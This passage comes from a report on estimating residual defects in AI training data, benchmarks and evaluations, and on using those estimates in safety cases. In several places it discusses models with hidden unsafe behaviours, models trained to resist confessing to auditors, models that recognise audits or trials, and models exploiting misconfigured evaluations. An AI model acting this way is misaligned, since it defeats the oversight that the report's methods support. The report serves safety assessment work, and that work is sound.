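| 30 of 30 | 3 | 27 | 4.5 | −85% |

In the last row, all the defects are equally hard, so the assumption holds, but the inspectors find too few for the formula to work. The errors were much smaller when hard defects were only moderately harder than easy ones. With inspectors of the same average skill, the median estimate was then 13% to 23% too low in the conditions with at least some easy defects.

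El-Emam and Laitenberger also tested whether the estimates led to good decisions. An organisation might inspect a document again if it thinks the inspectors found less than 57% of the defects, which was the average for code inspections in a review of published results. In the second row of the table, the inspectors found only about half, so a second inspection was nearly always the correct decision. Chapman's formula led to the correct decision in 22% of the simulations, while never reinspecting would have been correct in 12%. The formula also did better than never reinspecting in most other conditions where the inspectors did poorly, but it often led to the correct decision in less than 70% of simulations.

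An AI developer could use this method for faulty grading, which has about 20 defects per release to count. There are only two kind B defects, so the reviewers would rarely find enough of them to compare. If the two reviewers look for the same things, the estimate is best read as a minimum, because differences in how hard defects are to find make it too low. If the minimum number of defects left after a review is more than the developer can accept, staff can act without knowing the true number. If the estimate is acceptably low, they still need planted defects to find out whether both reviewers miss a group of hard ones.

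### Defect rates in benchmarks

Some measured defect rates already exist for the benchmarks that developers use to test their models. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, to be broken. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

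These are rates of residual defects, because the problems were already in use. Given these rates, an expert who thinks only 2% of the tasks in a new evaluation are faulty needs a good reason. Using them as introduction rates for training environments would be a mistake, because people check different things there and count different faults. The 30% and 42% figures probably differ partly for the same reason.

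Faulty tasks can make a test miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model solves at least 60% of the tasks in a test, and the model can solve 80%. If 30% of the tasks are faulty and even correct answers to them are marked wrong, the model scores 56% and the developer doesn't add the safeguards. Experts who estimate how often the test detects a dangerous ability should know how many of its tasks are faulty.

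OpenAI found a higher rate in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. These problems were the 27.6% of the set that models often failed to solve. Tests that reject correct solutions can cause such failures, so the rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower.

The audit found faults in 82 of the 500 problems, so the defect rate for the whole set is at least 16.4%. The 362 problems it did not cover are unlikely to be perfect, since a model that saw the official solution in training could pass a test that rejects other correct answers. Checking a small random sample of them would give a much better estimate. If staff examined 50 and found 5 faulty, they would estimate about 36 faulty problems among the 362 and a rate for the whole set of (82 + 36) / 500, or about 24%.

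Company staff can easily make the same mistake. They tend to examine environments in which a model scored suspiciously well, and these will be faulty much more often than environments in general. They can still use the result if they also examine a random sample of environments.

### Incidents without a denominator

A defect rate can be hard to estimate from a count of incidents, as the misconfigured evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show. The three incidents in more than 141,000 runs give a rate per run, but the barrier model uses the rate of misconfigurations per evaluation set-up. All three incidents apparently came from a single fault, and the number of set-ups in which that fault could have occurred is not public.

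Without knowing how many set-ups Anthropic used, nobody can tell whether the disclosure should raise or lower an expert's estimate. Suppose an expert thinks that 2% of set-ups are misconfigured in this way, and the organisers count that opinion as one fault in 50 set-ups. If Anthropic had used 20 set-ups, adding the disclosed fault would raise the estimate to 2 in 70, or 2.9%. If it had used 1,000, the estimate would fall to 2 in 1,050, or 0.2%. The lower figure assumes that the company's review would have found any other misconfigurations, including those that no model exploited.

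The incidents are useful even without a denominator. An expert who thought such a fault impossible was wrong, and developers can add it to their list of defect kinds, knowing that it can lead to an attack on a real company. Anthropic's admission that its monitoring did not cover these evaluations is even more useful, because it means the monitoring had zero probability of detecting the fault in them. If an expert had assumed 95%, the developer should simply replace that estimate with zero for any evaluation the monitoring still leaves out, with no need for a statistical update.

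Treating the three cases as three separate tests of a check would also be wrong. If a check detects 95% of breaches and its misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only about once in 8,000 times, so three misses would be very strong evidence against the 95% figure. But if one fault caused all three and the check could not detect that fault, they amount to a single miss, which happens one time in 20.

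A developer can collect the missing numbers with little effort. For each kind of defect, it should record how many set-ups, environments or datasets staff produced, how many they examined, and how many faults each check found, including weeks when a check found none.

### Borrowing a distribution

A developer with no records for a process can start from the records of a similar one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls a distribution borrowed this way a *lookalike distribution*. In his example, a company replaces its warehouse workers or older machines with an AI-driven robot. There are no data on the robot's delays, so analysts use the distribution of delays from older automated systems.

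Analysts can then adjust the borrowed distribution for the possibility that AI fails in new and more serious ways. With probability 1 − ε, the delay follows the borrowed distribution, and with a small probability ε, it follows another in which extreme values are much more common. Alternatively, analysts can start with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refit it as data on the robot arrive, and test whether its shape still fits. If it doesn't, they replace it with a distribution that allows more extreme values.

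An extreme case in AI development might be a release in which one bad instruction spoils many datasets. Suppose 95% of releases have two kind B defects on average, as borrowed records suggest, and 5% have 20. The overall average rises from 2 to 2.9. With the updated audit, the checks miss 36% of these defects, so the expected number of residual defects rises from 0.72 to 1.04. But the chance that at least one remains rises only from 51% to 54%, because most of the extra defects are in a few releases. The adjustment therefore matters more if the developer cares about how many defects remain than if it cares about whether any do.

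Perrier suggests that experts choose ε, so the method still depends on judgement for the part of the distribution that worries people most. New data correct that part slowly. If 5% of releases are terrible, there is a 36% chance that the next 20 will include none of them, and the borrowed distribution would then seem to fit well. Perrier tried the approach only on a simulated logistics company, so there is no evidence yet that borrowed distributions give accurate estimates for AI. It seems sensible to give these distributions little weight, so that a few observations from the developer's own process can outweigh them.

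### Choosing what to measure

A developer can't measure every input to a model, and some inputs affect the result much more than others. *Sensitivity analysis* shows how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from each input. Wagner (2006), in *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, applied it to a model of the costs and savings from seven kinds of software review and test. He calculated how much of the variance in the return on investment each input explains by itself.

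The kind of document that contains the defect, such as requirements or code, explained 47% of the variance. Staff effort on each check explained 12%, the average difficulty of finding a defect 7%, and the cost of labour only 0.1%. Wagner notes that document type may have come first because he had no data on how defects are distributed among documents and assumed that all types were equally likely. The ranking therefore reflects gaps in knowledge as well as the importance of each input. Difficulty explained only 7% of the variance by itself, but it was involved in 43% when its combined effects with other inputs are included.

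In a model that only multiplies its inputs, each input's share depends on its squared coefficient of variation (its variance divided by the square of its mean). The next table applies this to kind B in the running example, before anyone has planted defects. The distributions for the review and the test are invented, on the assumption that the experts know these checks better than they know the audit.

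| Input | Distribution | Share of variance explained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction rate | Gamma, shape 2, scale 1 | 55% |
| Detection by the review | Beta(2, 8) | 2% |
| Detection by the test | Beta(3, 7) | 4% |
| Detection by the audit | Beta(2, 2) | 22% |

The remaining 17% comes from combinations of inputs. The introduction rate is the most important unknown, but Wagner points out that such a ranking identifies the best input to measure only if all inputs take the same effort to measure, which is not the case here. Even if staff could examine ten datasets and miss nothing, they would most likely find no Kind B defects, because these affect only about 2 of 50 datasets. Counting the defects that the checks find takes less effort, but those counts are hard to interpret without knowing how well the checks work.

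The audit's detection probability for kind B is therefore the most useful quantity to measure. Testing the audit on ten planted defects reduces the standard deviation of the result from 96% of its mean to 81%. The test also lets the developer learn about the introduction rate from records it already has. Adding the three defects found in four past releases reduces the standard deviation to about 57% of the mean. Measuring the review's effectiveness instead would hardly help, because even knowing it exactly would remove only about 2% of the variance.

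This answer depends on the distributions. Measuring the review would have been worth more if the experts had been as unsure about it as they were about the audit. Each measurement can change the distributions, so the organisers should repeat the analysis after each one.

### When to discard old estimates

Every update assumes that the old and new data come from the same process. If the process changes, old data can make an estimate worse. A defect introduction rate from before Anthropic rebuilt its review in April 2026 might still be useful afterwards if engineers wrote environments the same way, but the old review's detection probability would not be.

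A check can also become less effective because the models it is used on have changed. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internal workings raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the group of models that was easiest to audit. For models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points on average. Some tools gave the agent false leads, which it followed instead of exploring by itself. A developer that adopts a new training method should therefore doubt its old figures for the audit, even if the audit hasn't changed.

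One way to decide whether the old data still apply is to run a new batch of planted defects and calculate how likely the result would be if nothing had changed. Suppose the developer's estimate of the audit's detection rate is Beta(5, 9), with a mean of 0.36, and the auditors then adopt a new tool and find 8 of 10 planted defects. Under the old distribution, a result at least this good has a probability of only 3%. Combining all the data would give a mean of 0.54, which is probably too high for the old audit and too low for the new one. Starting again from Beta(2, 2) and using only the new results gives 0.71.

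Ten defects are too few to reveal a smaller change. If the new tool raised the detection probability from 0.36 to 0.5, the auditors would typically find five of the ten, which would not be surprising under the old estimate. A result that fits the old estimate is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. If staff know that the training method, auditing tools or auditors' instructions have changed substantially, they should reduce the weight of the old data before seeing new results. Halving both parameters, from Beta(5, 9) to Beta(2.5, 4.5), keeps the mean at 0.36 but makes the estimate respond twice as fast to new data. After a complete replacement, such as a switch from human auditors to an AI agent, they should give the old data no weight.

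## Using the estimates in a safety case

The developer in the running example expects an average of 0.51 kind B defects (data that causes a hidden unsafe behaviour) to remain in a release, based on its updated figures. A manager can't judge from this number alone whether to use the model, because a defect does no harm until something triggers it. A *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) has to connect the number of defects to the harm they could do.

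### From defects to harm

The simplest connection is a multiplication:

Expected harm per year = residual defects × failures per defect per year × harm per failure

A *failure* is an occasion when a defect causes unsafe behaviour. As an invented example, suppose the model carries out 10 million tasks a year, a hidden behaviour appears in one task in 5 million, and each failure costs $200,000 on average. The expected harm is 0.51 × 2 × $200,000, or about $200,000 a year.

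Analysts could take the harm per failure from damage models like SaferAI's. The number of failures per defect is harder to estimate because nobody has seen the defects. If the behaviour appeared in one task in 50,000, the expected harm would be about $20 million. But experts may have no basis for choosing that rate over another.

### A limit on the failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) offers a way to do without this estimate. Suppose a defect causes λ failures per hour of use on average, and staff remove it the first time it causes one. The chance that it is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so its expected contribution to the failure rate from then on is:

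λ × e^(−λT)

After 1,000 hours of use, a defect that often causes failures has probably been removed, and one that rarely causes them contributes little to the risk of failure. The table shows the contributions at that point.

| Failure rate of the defect | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Expected contribution per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.005 failures |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | 3.7 failures |
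| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | 0.9 failures |

To find the worst case, differentiate the contribution with respect to λ, which gives e^(−λT) × (1 − λT). This is zero when λ = 1/T. Substituting that value gives a contribution of 1/(eT), and no other failure rate gives a higher one. With N defects, therefore:

Expected failure rate after time T ≤ N/(eT)

The 0.51 residual defects would cause at most 0.75 failures a year after a three-month trial, and at most 0.19 a year after a one-year trial.

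Bishop and Bloomfield later extended the theory to the chance of a failure within a given period. The calculation is simple when that period is as long as the trial. If a defect has a chance x of causing no failure during the trial, it has the same chance of causing none in an equal period afterwards. The chance that it causes no failure in the trial but causes one in the second period is x × (1 − x), which is at most 1/4. With 0.51 defects on average, the chance of a failure in the second period is at most 0.51/4, or about 13%.

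They also showed that analysts who are uncertain about N can put its expected value into the formula and still get a cautious answer. The expected value must be right, though, and a prediction made before the trial may need revising afterwards. For instance, if the trial reveals a defect, an estimate well below one looks doubtful.

Estimating N isn't always worthwhile. If a system has run for time T without failing, and analysts consider all failure rates equally likely beforehand, its expected failure rate is 1/T. The limit N/(eT) is lower than this only if N is less than e, or about 2.7. The limit is about a fifth of 1/T for kind B defects, but only about 12% lower than 1/T for the 2.4 grading defects (kind A).

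Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with failure records from an experiment, two sets of industrial data and a telephone switching system. The experiment used three programs with a total of 31 known defects, and most of the times to failure were on the safe side of the limit. The industrial systems' failure rates sometimes exceeded the limit, probably because people were starting to use the systems in new ways, but the long-term trends agreed with it fairly well. For N, Bishop and Bloomfield used the known number of defects in the experiment and assumed about 50% more defects than staff had found in the other systems. The comparisons therefore support the formula, but they don't show that anyone can estimate N in advance.

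The limit can also be too pessimistic. It is about four times too high if the defects' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* derives a tighter limit by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The theory assumes that each defect's failure rate stays constant, which requires people to keep using the system in the same way. It also assumes that staff notice and correct a defect as soon as it causes a failure, that correcting one defect does not affect the others, and that the defects' failure rates can be added together. Bishop and Bloomfield thought these assumptions most likely to hold for simple, mass-produced software that is easy to diagnose and correct.

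Stable use is unlikely for a general-purpose AI model, because people find new uses for it and developers give it new tools. When software has several modes of use, the limit applies once each mode has had its share of operating time, but a new mode has had none. For example, a model that has worked for a year without internet access has no operating time with internet access. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust a similar limit when the mix of tasks in use differs from the mix in testing. A developer could use this approach when familiar tasks become more common, but would still have no evidence about a kind of task that nobody tested.

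Staff may also fail to notice when a model misbehaves. If a defect causes d failures before anyone corrects it, the limit rises to N × d/(eT). For d = 20, the 0.51 defects could cause up to 15 failures a year after the three-month trial, instead of 0.75. There is no useful limit if nobody ever notices the failures.

Corrections are another problem. A programmer can often change one line and leave the rest of the program alone, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Bishop and Bloomfield allow for a correction that introduces a new defect by counting that defect's operating time from the correction. After retraining, a cautious developer would have to count the whole model's operating time from zero. With updates as frequent as GPT-4o's, that time would rarely exceed a few months.

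Adversaries pose the worst difficulty. A strange sequence of words that makes a model ignore its safeguards might never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for it, use it every day and publish it. A model that recognises the trial could cause the same problem, because it might then not fail even in a long trial.

The limit therefore seems usable for accidental defects in a fixed internal task, where staff keep logs and check the model's work. It should not support a claim about deliberate misuse, or about a model that may be able to recognise the trial.

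### Writing the claim

Safety engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, evidence is the data that support it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a version called Assurance 2.0, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also recommends for AI. In this version, side-claims state the conditions that an argument needs, and *defeaters* are reasons to doubt part of the case. For example, a claim may be false, the evidence may be poor, or the claim may not follow from the evidence.

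The running example could look like this, if the developer wants to use its model as a coding agent inside the company:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | After a three-month trial, the model is safe enough for three more months of internal coding work |
| Supporting claims | Few hidden behaviours remain; those that do are unlikely to cause a failure; a failure is unlikely to do serious damage |
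| Evidence | The experts' estimates and calibration scores; the audit's 3 finds among 10 planted defects; the logs of the trial |
| Side-claims | The planted defects resemble natural ones; the later work resembles the trial; staff notice failures |
| Defeater | The model may recognise audits and trials |

The experts' estimates are direct evidence only of what the experts believe. To use them as evidence about defects, the developer also has to argue that the experts are good at making such estimates, so the safety case should include their calibration scores.

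A reader of the case should be able to see the number, its uncertainty and the objections together. The developer might write:

> After the three-month trial, the probability that a hidden behaviour on the attached list will cause a failure in the next three months of internal coding work is at most 13%. The 90% interval for the expected number of behaviours that remain is 0.2 to 1.1, which would put this limit between 5% and 28%. These figures assume that the work and the tools stay the same, staff notice and correct any failure, and the model does not behave better because it recognises the trial. The claim lapses if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. One of the five experts disagrees because she thinks the model recognises audits, so that the audit finds only 10% of the behaviours that reach it. This would raise the limit to 21%. She also expects the model to recognise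 the trial, in which case the limit does not apply. She puts the chance that at least one hidden behaviour on the list is present at 57%.

If one failure in 20 would cause serious damage, the claim implies that the chance of serious damage is at most about 0.6%. A manager might find that acceptable, but the figure depends on every assumption in the second paragraph.

### Doubt about the assumptions

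Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how to include such doubt in the number. Suppose an expert claims that a system's probability of failure is no higher than y, but sees a chance x that the claim is wrong. In the worst case, the probability of failure is exactly y if the claim is right, and failure is certain if it is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then at most:

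(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

If staff are 90% confident in the assumptions behind the sample claim, the 13% limit on the chance of a failure rises to 22%, and the chance of serious damage rises from 0.6% to about 11%. Almost all of that 11% comes from doubt about the assumptions, so a more precise estimate of N would hardly reduce it. These figures use an extreme worst case, in which failure and serious damage are certain if the assumptions are false. To use a lower figure for serious damage, the developer would have to argue for a limit on its chance if the assumptions were false.

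Engineers sometimes try to deal with doubt by aiming for a much stronger claim than they need. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they gather evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000, and then use only the weaker figure. Using the formula, Bloomfield and colleagues found that this works only if the engineers are at least 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. For a requirement of one failure in 100,000 demands, the engineers would need more than 99.999% confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider implausible for any real expert.

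A small doubt can matter even without such a severe worst case. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which twelve experts estimated the failure rate of a safety function. Three gave it a very high rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about one in 100, because they allowed a small chance that the rate was much higher.

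### A study of a cyber safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in a safety case for AI. They used an *inability argument*, an argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. The main claim was that releasing the model posed no unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims were that the model would not help attackers with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it posed no risk of new kinds of attack.

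They worked out part of the second claim in detail, with invented specifics. One step was the claim that within seven days of a new kind of attack, the company would detect it and take the model offline. The evidence for the last stage was a successful test of the emergency procedure. A defeater was that executives might not follow the procedure under real pressure, when shutting down the model would be expensive. Someone has to forecast how likely they are to follow it, since no test result can settle that.

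To make such forecasts reproducible, Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 different roles. In each round, every copy gave a probability and then received a summary of the group's answers. There were up to five rounds, with an early stop if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

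The researchers first tested this procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. It was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters on these questions and gave less extreme probabilities. They then used it to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. Ten repetitions gave similar results, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

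The procedure is more reproducible than a human panel, and outsiders can inspect the prompts and the code. But the copies share their training, as SaferAI's simulated specialists did, so all ten repetitions may contain the same mistake. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters were between 62% and 73%, so they barely help in deciding which of those seven to address first.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident a developer must be in each part of the argument. For a fragment with seven parts that must all be true, 95% confidence in each part gives only 70% confidence in the whole. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They conclude that such high confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially where a part depends on a forecast, and harder still for a complete safety case.

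This result applies to independent claims that must all hold. Barrett and colleagues note that several arguments for the same claim might give better results. That would help only to the extent that the arguments have different weaknesses, just as an extra check helps little if it misses the same defects as the others.

### The dispute over numbers

People who favour numerical estimates argue that using them reveals what a safety case depends on. In the sample claim, the calculation shows that the assumptions matter more than the estimate of N. The words "very low risk" would have hidden this. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case. They propose ranking defeaters by how likely they are to hold, how much they would damage the case and how much work they would take to resolve.

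Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical confidence, and only one had a positive view. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some proposed methods for quantifying confidence could give implausible results, and that the inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them.

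Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, objects that engineers tend to rely on expert judgement at the hardest steps, where they have neither data nor a scientific theory, and often without evidence that the experts are accurate. If the experts could fully explain how they reached a number, others could check the explanation instead of trusting the number. Strigini also warns that a number can influence a decision even when everyone knows it is unreliable, and that managers may be more confident in it than the experts who supplied it.

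This criticism applies to only some of the inputs in the running example. Strigini would accept an expert with relevant experience and a record of accurate judgements in similar circumstances. An engineer can build such a record for common grading faults, but nobody has one for judging whether a model recognises an audit. The dissenting expert's objection depends on that judgement.

Bloomfield and colleagues think that risk assessment needs numerical confidence, but they distrust claims that rest mainly on expert judgement or on having followed a standard process. They suggest discounting such claims heavily, for example by a factor of 100, so that a claimed failure probability of one in 10,000 would count as one in 100.

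For AI specifically, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that red-teaming, random testing and similar methods give very low confidence, because no theory connects a model's test results to its behaviour in use. Some critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours, which is far beyond anyone's experience. By the N/(eT) limit, a system with one expected defect would need up to 370 million hours of operation, or 42,000 years, to support a claim of such a low failure rate. A million copies of a model could accumulate those hours in about 15 days, but the hours would count as evidence only if the copies' work resembled all later work and staff noticed every failure.

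They also point out that the accidents of modern aircraft came from problems in the software's requirements, not from engineers failing to build the software as specified. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements had not dealt with the danger posed by a single faulty sensor. A barrier model for AI has the same weakness if its list of defects is incomplete.

One reply to these critics is to reduce how much the safety case has to prove. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how this was done at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would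 be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Regulators accepted this figure on the basis of qualitative evidence, and extensive testing later supported it. Completing 4,602 realistic test demands without failure is enough for 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

An AI developer could add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, a simple, thoroughly checked component that blocks unsafe actions. If a guard reliably prevented a coding agent from reaching outside systems, the safety case would depend less on how many hidden behaviours the model has. Building a guard is probably a better use of effort than trying to become 99.9% confident in an audit.

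Another reply is to use the numbers only for comparison. According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute confidence values that Assurance 2.0 produces. They would use the values to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most.

The critics seem right that nobody can yet justify a precise probability of severe harm from a frontier model. But their objection applies equally to calling the risk "very low", since that phrase rests on the same judgements and is harder to check. Strigini's objection that people will trust a number too much is a better reason to avoid giving one. A wide interval and a prominent statement of dissent should reduce that danger but will not remove it.

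### Which decisions an estimate can support

Choosing which check to improve requires the least accuracy. If the audit detects kind B defects with the updated probability of 0.36, raising that probability by 0.2 would cut the number that remain by 31%, while raising the review's by 0.2 would cut it by 25%. The introduction rate affects both options equally, so the choice would be the same even if the experts had overestimated that rate tenfold. The choice would change only if the audit found fewer than 20% of the defects that reach it, which is near the bottom of its 90% interval.

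Comparing releases is more demanding because any error in the estimates must be proportionally the same for both. If the experts underestimate the number of defects by half in both an old and a new release, the ratio between the two will still be right. The errors do not cancel if something affects only one release, such as a new training method that makes hidden behaviours harder to find.

To show that a model meets an absolute threshold, the developer needs accurate values for the number of defects, how often they cause failures, how much damage the failures do, and how likely the assumptions are to be wrong. It is easier to show that a model doesn't meet the threshold. The lower end of the 90% interval for residual kind B defects is 0.2, which is above the earlier limit of 0.1, so the developer can reject the release. To approve a release, the developer would need the upper end to be below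 0.1 and good reasons to believe the assumptions.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that the confidence needed depends on the decision as well as the system. They ask how much harm could occur before anyone noticed that the decision was wrong, and whether the developer could recover. A company can stop an internal trial within minutes, but it can't recall a model whose weights other people have downloaded. The same estimate might therefore be enough to justify an internal trial but not to justify releasing the weights.

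### What regulators and companies ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers to estimate risk but does not require numbers. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". They must also define measurable risk tiers, which can be based on the model's capabilities instead of the probability of harm. Finally, they must justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second paragraph of the sample claim could serve this purpose.

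In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That decision comes earlier than release, when there is no finished model and no operating time to put into the N/(eT) limit, so any numbers would have to come from the training data, the environments and the checks on them. A safety case can be made entirely in words, so requiring one does not by itself commit a developer to estimating a defect rate or a probability of harm.
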